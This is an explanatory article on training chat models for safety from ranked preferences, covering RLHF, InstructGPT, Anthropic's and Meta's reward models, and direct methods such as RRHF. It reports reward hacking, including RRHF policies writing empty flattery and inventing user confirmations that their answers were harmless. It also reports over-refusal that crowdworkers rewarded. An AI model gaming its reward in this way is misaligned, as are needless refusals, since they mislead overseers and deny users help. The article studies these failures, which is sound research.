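# Training safer chat models on ranked preferences

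## Background: ranked answers, training and safety measures

Preference training is a stage in making chat models. People or other AI models compare several answers to the same prompt, and developers train the chat model on the results. Developers use preference training to make answers more helpful and to make the model safer, meaning that it should not help with crimes, abuse its users or otherwise produce harmful content. The methods differ considerably in their mathematics, but they use the same kind of data and mostly have the same objective.

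### From text predictor to chat model

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A page that opens with a question may continue with more questions or with dangerous advice, and a good predictor will reproduce either.

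The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example answers, and training makes those answers more probable. For InstructGPT the examples covered about 13,000 prompts. Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives answer y to prompt x, and y* for the example answer. SFT then minimises the following quantity, in the notation of *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025):

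$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right]$$

The result is an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests instead of merely continuing them.

That expression includes only one answer per prompt. The loss raises the likelihood of that answer and, as *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) notes, disregards other plausible ones. Because probabilities sum to one, making the example more likely must make something else less likely, but the loss does not specifically penalize the more harmful alternative. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model of 350 million parameters on only the better answer from each pair in a dataset of ranked answers, while tracking the probability of the worse answer. Both probabilities rose together, and the worse answer sometimes ended up more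 probable than the better one. A likely reason is that the two answers in a pair share a topic, a register and much of their wording. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, but the loss lacks this penalty at any model size.

SFT can still make a model safer, since a model trained on sensible refusals will learn to refuse. But SFT cannot use a judgement that one answer is safer than another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and the same is often true of judgements of safety. For example, someone who could not write a good reply to a person in crisis may still recognise the better of two replies.

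### What a training record holds

The simplest record is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, consists of about 160,000 such pairs, according to *Suan* (2026). Other projects collect longer lists. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) explains that ranking a list saves reading time because the labeller reads the prompt only once.

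Some datasets also label each answer on its own. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) built one such dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, at Peking University. Its annotators ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each answer also has a safety label, with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. An invented record in that style, with a third answer added, shows what the extra fields are for. Suppose the prompt asks how to read a partner's messages without the partner noticing.

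| Answer | Place by helpfulness | Place by harmlessness | Safety label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Names a hidden monitoring app and explains how to install it | 1 | 3 | unsafe |
| B. Warns that this may be illegal and suggests raising the suspicion openly | 2 | 1 | safe |
| C. Declines in one sentence | 3 | 2 | safe |

When a prompt asks for spyware, a labeller who ranks answers by helpfulness puts the one that provides it first. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) say in *BSO* that the most helpful response to a dangerous prompt is often the most unsafe one, so data collected to teach helpfulness can reward harm.

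Ranking for harmlessness removes that problem, but "chosen" then marks only the safer of two answers, and both may be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a check in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the safety of answers in two datasets. It rated 82.2% of the chosen answers in a sample of PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe, compared with 6.6% in HH-RLHF. However, it rated 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF as safe, so most of those pairs contrast two acceptable answers. Pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one made up 16% of the PKU-SafeRLHF sample and 8% of the HH-RLHF sample. A different judge would produce different shares, perhaps very different ones. Still, the labels do not justify treating "chosen" as "safe" in training.

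### From an order to a probability

Labellers disagree. Those who worked on InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The standard formulas therefore treat an order as noisy evidence of hidden scores. The Bradley–Terry model covers two answers. It gives each answer a score r and turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

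Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap pushes it towards one. The Plackett–Luce model extends the idea to a full ranking of K answers. It treats the ranking as a series of picks, first the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

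With K = 2 this is Bradley–Terry again.

Suppose the three answers in the table, A, B and C, have helpfulness scores of 2, 1 and 0. Under Bradley–Terry, A beats B with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.73. The probability of a full order is calculated from the exponentials of the scores, which are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. A comes first with probability 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67, and B then beats C with probability 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.49 for the order A, B, C, compared with 0.17 if all six possible orders were equally likely.

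These formulas depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as scores of 2, 1 and 0, so a score learned from rankings alone has no natural zero and no threshold below which an answer counts as unsafe. Labels on individual answers can supply that threshold, which is much of the reason for collecting them.

A ranking also loses the size of the differences between answers. Liu and colleagues compare two lists of three answers, one with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A method that uses only the order treats the lists alike, although the second is close to a tie. In safety data, the first list might range from a sound answer to a lethal one. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in their survey of the methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, object to giving each answer a single score. People sometimes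 prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Annotators also differ in their values. The survey cites a result that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the distinct groups among them, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

### The objective most methods share

Given scores, the aim might seem obvious: train the model to give high-scoring answers. Most methods add a brake. The model in training, which the literature calls the policy, pays a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy, the reference model π_ref, which is usually the model as SFT left it:

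$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a given prompt x, it is the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers y sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models give each answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model would seldom give.

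The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. Suppose A, B and C are the only possible answers, and the reference model gives each with equal probability. With β = 10, the best policy under the objective stays close to the reference model, giving A, B and C 37%, 33% and 30% of the time. With β = 1, it gives them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives A almost every time.

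The penalty guards against errors in the reward model, which supplies the scores. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which that model is accurate. It also keeps answers varied. Without it, the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring reply. But the penalty alone does not make the policy safe. In the example, A is the spyware answer, and a low β drives the policy towards it because the scores measured only helpfulness. A high β would preserve the reference model's behaviour, including any unsafe habits. A few methods, such as ORPO, do not use a reference model.

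### How researchers measure safety

The most common measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful answer. A lower rate means a safer model. The rate depends heavily on which answers count as harmful. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used test, does not count vague or very short answers, or answers that discuss the harmful act without carrying it out. It does count harmful content accompanied by warnings, and clear attempts whose code contains errors.

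Two laboratories can report the same jailbreak success rate and mean different things by it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to state whether success means a policy violation, a failure to refuse, useful assistance or a completed task, and whether the percentage counts answers or prompts. For example, a model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten scores 10% if testers count answers. If they try each prompt ten times and count every prompt that draws at least one harmful answer, it scores about 65%, assuming the attempts are independent.

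The harmless ratio is the share of test answers judged safe, so higher is safer. Nguyen and colleagues compute it with a cost model, which is trained on safety judgements to score how harmful an answer is. An answer passes if its cost is zero or less. *PKU-SafeRLHF* offers some support for that threshold, since zero on its cost scale fell about where human raters drew the line between unsafe and safe. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) calls the same fraction the safety score and uses GPT-4 to decide which answers are harmless. GPT-4 is used here as a judge model, a language model that labels or scores the answers of the models under test. Judges of this kind make mistakes, and nearly all the safety figures in this literature depend on them.

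A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero and a harmless ratio of 100%, but it is useless. Testers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) reports such a measure alongside the attack success rate for three versions of GPT-3.5, each fine-tuned on a different mixture of attacks and ordinary requests. The harmless test prompts included 160 questions about why something harmful is bad, which a crude filter would block.

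| Version | Attack success rate | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT-1 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| SFT-2 | 0.55% | 2.7% |
| SFT-3 | 0.39% | 4.3% |

The third version's attack success rate is 0.16 percentage points lower than the second's, but its rate of needless refusals is 1.6 points higher. Anyone shown only the attack success column would pick the third. The researchers selected these versions because none of their other models beat them on both measures at once, so within the table one measure had to worsen as the other improved. The table shows the size of this tradeoff for one training recipe, but it doesn't prove that every recipe must make it. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which misses unusual wordings.

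A model can do well on both measures and still be unhelpful. If it replied to every prompt with a remark about the weather, it would assist no attack, and a phrase search would find no refusals. A safety test therefore also needs a measure of helpfulness.

### Where researchers part

Researchers disagree mainly about whether to train a separate reward model to produce the scores r. Some do, and then optimise the policy against that model. Others consider this step unnecessary and train the policy directly on the pairs, using a loss such as direct preference optimisation (DPO).

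Researchers also disagree about whether a single ranking can capture both helpfulness and safety, when the spyware answer ranks first for helpfulness and last for safety. The InstructGPT team prioritized helpfulness in the training data and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, and left the harder design decisions to later work. Some researchers have since labeled safety separately and treated it as a constraint.

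Researchers also disagree about who should rank the answers, because paid annotators are slow and often contradict one another, while AI models are cheap but make errors of their own. It is also unclear how much the choice of loss matters. Raheja and Pochhi sort the methods by their preference model, by how they restrain the policy, and by where their training answers come from. When one published method beats another, the reason may therefore be the data rather than the loss.

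## Learning a reward from rankings and then optimising it

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to people's rankings. The policy then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

The best argument for learning a reward model first is that it can score answers nobody has ranked. People can rank only a limited number of answers, and the policy's answers keep changing during training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the reward model as a way to avoid asking people about every answer the policy generates.

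In the spyware example, the policy might stop naming a monitoring app after some training, but instead explain how to copy the partner's messages from a backup. No labeller has ranked that reply, and a fixed set of pairs may contain nothing like it. If the reward model has learned what was wrong with the app answer, it will score the new reply low too, and the next update will make that reply less likely. The policy then learns from the mistakes it currently makes. This depends on the reward model being right about unfamiliar answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the main dangers of RLHF to the same feature, that the policy keeps producing answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

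Training on rankings can also teach a model to write better replies than its annotators would. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *LLAMA 2* how Meta trained its chat model, Llama 2-Chat. They noticed that the model's safe replies were often more detailed than those the average annotator wrote. After collecting a few thousand written examples of safe replies, they relied on preferences instead.

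### InstructGPT, step by step

After supervised fine-tuning, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank answers to about 33,000 prompts. They turned each ranking of K answers into all K(K−1)/2 possible pairs, dropping ties. For one prompt, the reward model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the higher-ranked answer in each pair and y_l the lower-ranked one. This is the Bradley–Terry probability of the observed choice, turned into a loss. If a reward model gives three ranked answers the same score, the loss is 0.69. If it scores them 2, 1 and 0 in the right order, the loss falls to 0.25.

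The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, because each answer appears in K−1 of them. When the team shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping a prompt's pairs together in one training step fixed this and took less compute, because the model had to process each answer only once. The team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for every policy, including the one with 175 billion, because training was less stable with a larger reward model.

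The last stage used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. The policy receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets one score for it. A further network, the value function, predicts the score in advance. The difference between the outcome and the prediction yields an advantage A_t for each token, which is positive if things went better than expected. PPO then maximises

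$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

Here ρ_t is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective stops improving once the token's probability has risen by 20%, so one lucky answer cannot change the policy very much. This clipping limits the size of each update, while the KL penalty limits the total drift from the SFT model. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 sampled answers to about 31,000 prompts.

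PPO made the model worse at some standard language tests, such as reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this decline by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the updates, and they called the resulting models InstructGPT. Making the KL penalty a hundred times stronger did not reverse the decline.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. The safety results were much less clear. The researchers had the models continue 5,000 prompts and used an automatic classifier, the Perspective API, to score how toxic the continuations were. These are the mean scores for the models with 175 billion parameters, where lower is better:

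| Instruction given with the prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about equally toxic when given no such instruction, and far more toxic when told to be offensive. Human raters also found an improvement only under the respectful instruction. Training had therefore made the model better at following instructions. The raters judged the SFT models least toxic but also liked those models' answers least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the answers were very short or broken.

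Bias did not improve either. The team used two sets of paired sentences, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, and measured how evenly each model split its probability between the sentences in a pair, with an even split counting as no bias. With no instruction, the largest InstructGPT and GPT-3 models scored nearly the same. With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT's split was less even than GPT-3's on both sets, so it counted as more biased. The measure is crude because it counts any strong preference as bias, whether or not the preference matches a stereotype.

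Labellers also marked answers for violent content, harmful advice and similar faults, but these were too rare in answers to customers' prompts to reveal a difference. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT gave tips, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to their decision to put helpfulness first during training. InstructGPT is therefore good evidence that RLHF can teach a model what labellers reward, but weak evidence about safety, because the labellers were mostly rewarding helpfulness.

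### Anthropic's two kinds of preference

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model for safety as well as helpfulness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected a separate dataset for each goal from crowdworkers, people who do paid tasks online. The crowdworkers talked to a model that offered two replies at every turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others, called red teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Red-teaming conversations continued from the more harmful reply, but training treated the other reply as the better one. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and agreed with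 their choices only about 63% of the time.

A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance on the red-teaming pairs, and one trained only on red-teaming data did much worse than chance on the helpfulness pairs. Training on irrelevant data would have given an accuracy of about 50%, so a result far below that means that the qualities preferred in one dataset were often the ones rejected in the other.

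A reward model trained on both datasets could learn to score both helpfulness and harmlessness, and larger models did this better. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness data ten times its usual weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in their largest, with 52 billion. Policies trained on both kinds of data were much harder to provoke into harmful responses than policies trained on helpfulness data alone.

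Earlier in the project, though, many policies had learned to give the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The way the team collected its data explains much of this. A worker looking for the more harmful of two replies will rarely choose "I can't answer that", so the refusal usually ends up as the better reply in the pair. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) later said outright in *Constitutional AI* that the crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness.

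A better reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator". Each of their red-teaming conversations continued from the worse reply, so after the first turn the data contained hardly any examples of good responses. Refusing is also easier to learn than helping, because the model only has to recognise a dangerous request. The policy's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range in the training data while its helpfulness scores still had room to rise.

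The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They also planned to have workers choose the best reply to a harmful request, although early attempts had confused people by asking them to provoke the model and reward its good behaviour at the same time. I think the problem came more from the labelling task than from reinforcement learning, because a method that trained directly on the same pairs would probably have learned to favour refusals as well.

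### Llama 2's two reward models

Because of this conflict, Touvron and colleagues trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. For each comparison, one of Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The annotators made more than 1.4 million comparisons. For the safety data, they also recorded whether each answer was safe. Both answers were safe in 47% of the pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. In the remaining 18%, the preferred answer was safe and the other was not. The team discarded pairs in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

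To put back some of the information that a plain ranking loses, Touvron and colleagues added a margin m to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ranking}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. The margin is larger when the annotator saw a bigger difference. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher. With no margin, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1 (an invented figure), it is 0.69, and the gap has to grow to two points before the loss falls back to 0.31. The team found that the margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference.

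Each reward model agreed with annotators more often than the other on its own type of comparison, but the gap was much larger for helpfulness. On helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety pairs, the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons, which probably explains why it didn't collapse on safety as Anthropic's helpfulness-only models had. Both models did far better on pairs where annotators had rated one answer significantly better. On safety pairs of this kind, the safety model reached 94.3% and the helpfulness model 89.9%.

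With two reward models, the developers also need a rule for combining them. Llama 2's rule switches between the safety score R_s and the helpfulness score R_h:

$$R_c(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} R_s(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ carries a safety tag, or } R_s(y \mid x) < 0.15 \\ R_h(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The team tagged prompts that might draw an unsafe answer. These invented scores show how the rule works:

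| Prompt | Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | Explains how to install spyware | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Tagged | Warns the user and suggests a conversation | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Untagged | Gives a good soup recipe | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Untagged | Gives plainly dangerous medical advice | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Untagged | Gives medical advice with a subtle, dangerous error | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

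The spyware answer gets no credit for being helpful, as intended. The last row shows the rule's weakness. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. If a prompt has no tag, an unsafe answer that the threshold misses gets its full helpfulness score. The rule also ignores the helpfulness model on tagged prompts, so only the safety model can distinguish a useful safe answer from a curt refusal. Safe RLHF, a later method, uses an explicit constraint on harm instead of a switch. Before training on the result, the team rescaled the scores and subtracted a KL penalty.

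Meta used two training algorithms, rejection sampling and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In rejection sampling, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developers fine-tune the model on the chosen answers. The model stays fixed while these answers are collected, whereas PPO samples one answer per prompt and updates the model as it goes. The team used only rejection sampling up to the fourth of five versions of the model, and afterwards applied PPO on top. It ran rejection sampling only on the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on that model's chosen answers. The third version got worse at writing rhymes, so the team began to include the best answers from all earlier versions, which it says solved the problem.

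To test the effect on safety, Touvron and colleagues compared a version trained with adversarial prompts in the RLHF stage with one trained without them. The adversarial prompts raised safety scores, especially for the worst answers, and barely changed helpfulness scores. But the scores came from Meta's own reward models, and the policy had been trained to score well on them, so they were not a neutral measure. The team recognised this and used GPT-4 as a second judge when it compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT. Llama 2-Chat won by less under GPT-4 than under Meta's reward models.

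OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all since replaced the models in these three accounts. The accounts describe what learned rewards did for safety in 2022 and 2023, and we shouldn't infer today's training practice from them. Researchers still study the method, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, discusses RLHF alongside newer approaches. This continued research doesn't establish how much any current model's behaviour on harmful requests is due to a reward learned from preferences.

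### Reward hacking

The most serious objection to RLHF is that the policy may learn to score well on the reward model without producing what people want. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation when more training raises the reward model's score while real quality falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy does get better at earning a high score, but the score no longer reflects what people want.

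Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been very expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against those, and checked the results with the gold model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

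$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score rises at first, peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and then falls. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem. Larger policies did not overoptimise noticeably more or less than small ones. The gold model was itself a neural network, so the experiment shows the shape of the failure more reliably than the point at which it would begin with human judges.

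Bai and colleagues found similar signs in human data. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of the two models. The reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. The test can miss errors that both reward models share, and they quite likely share some because the same pool of crowdworkers produced both halves.

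The KL penalty does not prevent this by itself, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which cites the results of Gao and his co-authors. A better reply from defenders of RLHF is to keep collecting new preferences on the policy's latest answers. Meta did so every week, and Touvron and colleagues saw no divergence between their reward models and a more general one trained on public data. They suspected the regular updates were the reason but did not isolate the effect.

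Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test in which they trained two policies on equal amounts of data, one using only the original comparisons and the other a mixture that included comparisons of newer models' answers. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. However, the experiment covered only helpfulness, and the newest data contained no red-teaming comparisons, so it does not show that fresh feedback keeps a safety reward reliable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that the gains from repeated retraining shrink over time.

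Dropping the reward model does not remove the problem either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly. Reward hacking is a good reason to stop training early and to test the result with people, but it is a weaker argument than it seems for choosing direct methods over RLHF.

### Cost and sensitivity to settings

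Besides the policy, PPO requires a reference model, a reward model and a value function, and the policy must write new answers throughout training. Ouyang and colleagues report that training their largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 4.9 for the SFT model. They point out that pre-training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so RLHF added less than 2%. That argument is persuasive for a company that pre-trains its own models, but a small laboratory that starts from somebody else's model has more reason to care that RLHF took twelve times as much computing as SFT. Annotation also costs money, although direct methods need preference data too. None of the three projects tested PPO against DPO, which appeared only in 2023, so their results don't show whether the extra computing was worth it.

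PPO can also fail if the settings are wrong. In OpenAI's tests on its two smaller model sizes, every PPO run without pre-training text diverged once the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, went above about 0.000008. Mixing in pre-training text seemed to make training less fragile. Human ratings were poor both with no KL penalty and with a coefficient of 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Meta used 0.005 or 0.01, depending on model size. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and wondered whether they needed the penalty at all. Each team's reward had its own scale, so these coefficients are not directly comparable and a newcomer cannot simply copy them. Bai and colleagues also had to stop some unstable runs early, and found small models harder to keep stable than large ones.

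A developer with enough computing power can search for good settings, as Ouyang and colleagues did at OpenAI. But they chose their settings by human ratings of overall quality, and the settings that people rate highest may not produce the safest model.

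## Training directly on the ranking

A language model already assigns a probability to every answer it could write. If that probability can serve as the score, developers do not need reinforcement learning. They can train the model on the ranked answers with one supervised loss that makes better answers more probable relative to worse ones.

Direct methods are simpler than PPO. They need one or two models instead of four, and their training loop looks much like ordinary fine-tuning. They can also learn from answers written by people or by stronger models, whereas PPO learns only from answers the policy itself generates. A reward model also adds no human judgements beyond the rankings it was trained on.

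Direct methods give up one advantage of RLHF, a score for each new answer the policy writes. So if a model trained not to recommend the monitoring app still recommends copying the messages from a backup, developers have to collect new rankings.

### RRHF

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, scored each answer by its average log-probability per token under the policy:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

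Dividing by the length |y_i| keeps the score from favoring short replies. A refusal of 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.2 has a total of −12, while a careful reply of 100 tokens with an average of −0.9 has a total of −90. Without the division, the refusal would score far higher, even though its tokens are less probable on average.

The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRHF}} = \sum_{y_j \succ y_i} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)\; -\; \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^{*}_t \mid x, y^{*}_{<t})$$

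The first part is a hinge penalty. It is zero for a pair if the better answer has the higher score, and otherwise equals the gap between them. The second part is the usual SFT loss on the best answer, y*. Suppose the best, middle and worst answers have mean log-probabilities of −1.2, −0.9 and −1.5:

| Pair | Worse answer's score minus the better one's | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best and middle | −0.9 − (−1.2) = 0.3 | 0.3 |
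| Best and worst | −1.5 − (−1.2) = −0.3 | 0 |
| Middle and worst | −1.5 − (−0.9) = −0.6 | 0 |

The ranking loss is 0.3, all of it from the one pair in the wrong order. The hinge term raises the best answer's score and lowers the middle one's until the two are equal, then stops. Yuan and colleagues left out a margin because the results were good without one and tuning it would have taken time.

The imitation term never stops training the policy to copy the best answer on the list, which is awkward for safety data because that answer can still be unsafe. In the PKU-SafeRLHF sample described earlier, a judge model rated most of the chosen answers unsafe, and on those pairs the term would train the policy to write unsafe answers.

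For their main tests, Yuan and colleagues used Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and two models with 7 billion parameters, Meta's LLaMA and a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions, called Alpaca. They had the starting model write four answers to each prompt, added the two from the dataset, and ranked all six with a public reward model trained on the same Anthropic data. So RRHF, as they tested it, did not use reinforcement learning but still used a learned reward.

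Yuan and colleagues also used the same reward model to score the results. Alpaca's mean reward was −1.18 before training and −1.03 after PPO. With RRHF it was −1.03 or −0.96, depending on how they sampled the candidates. Starting from LLaMA, RRHF reached −1.34 and PPO −1.62. They write that RRHF did consistently better, but one of its two Alpaca scores only tied PPO's. In 100 comparisons by people, RRHF beat PPO 27 times, lost 25 and tied 48. Overall, the two methods seem to have done about equally well, and RRHF did so with about 30 lines added to standard fine-tuning code.

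The team also tested whether the policy's probabilities work as a score for answers. After RRHF training, Alpaca gave the human-preferred answer the higher score in 61.75% of test pairs. The reward model that ranked its training data did so in 68.49%, while Alpaca before this training and Alpaca trained with PPO both did worse than chance. The policy had therefore learned a usable score, though a less accurate one than the reward model's.

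RRHF depends heavily on the candidate answers. The trained policy's average reward came close to the average for each list's best candidate, so the method mostly teaches a model to write as well as the best answer it has seen. When the researchers trained on only the two answers from the dataset, all three starting models ended with a reward of −1.31, which for Alpaca was worse than before RRHF training.

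New answers from the trained policy helped, but they also brought back reward hacking. In one run, the policy supplied new candidates throughout training, as in PPO. Its reward jumped to 0.34, but its replies were friendly and meaningless, full of thanks and offers of further help. Some policies even added an invented exchange in which the user confirmed that the answer was harmless and helpful, so the team had to cut off these exchanges before scoring. A KL penalty made the replies sensible again and still gave a reward of −0.86, better than ordinary RRHF. But the penalty required a reference model and another setting to tune, which RRHF was supposed to avoid.

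In one example that Yuan and colleagues print, a user who has just heard that vinegar whitens clothes is thinking of using Clorox as well. The RRHF model replies that Clorox is also an option, explains that it is bleach and suggests baking soda. This reply is worrying because bleach mixed with vinegar gives off chlorine gas. The dataset's own reply at least called Clorox more toxic than vinegar.

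The team also trained a general chat model, Wombat, on about 46,000 prompts. ChatGPT scored five answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the total determined the ranking. Safety counted for a quarter of the total, and the instructions defined it as refusing sexual or criminal requests. To take an invented example, an answer that explains how to install spyware could score 5, 5, 5 and 1, for a total of 16, and outrank a curt refusal that scored 2, 3, 5 and 5, for a total of 15. Wombat beat Alpaca on 80 general questions and lost to ChatGPT. Yuan and colleagues ran no safety benchmark, but they warn that Wombat may produce unsafe answers and restrict it to research.

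### From a hinge to a full ranking

SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback), another method from 2023, also applies a hinge penalty to each pair, but the penalty reaches zero only when the better answer leads by a set margin. Liu and colleagues give the loss for a later version as max(0, 1 − (s_w − s_l)), where s_w and s_l are the scores of the better and worse answers. Each score is β times the log of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. If the better answer's score is 0.4 higher, RRHF's type of hinge gives a loss of zero, while this one gives a loss of 0.6.

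Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, replaced the separate pairs with the whole order. Their method, PRO, uses the same average log-probabilities as RRHF but puts them into the Plackett–Luce formula. With the answers numbered from best to worst, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K}e^{p_i}} \;+\; \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

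Each term in the sum covers one of the formula's successive picks. The SFT loss on the best answer, weighted by λ, keeps the text fluent.

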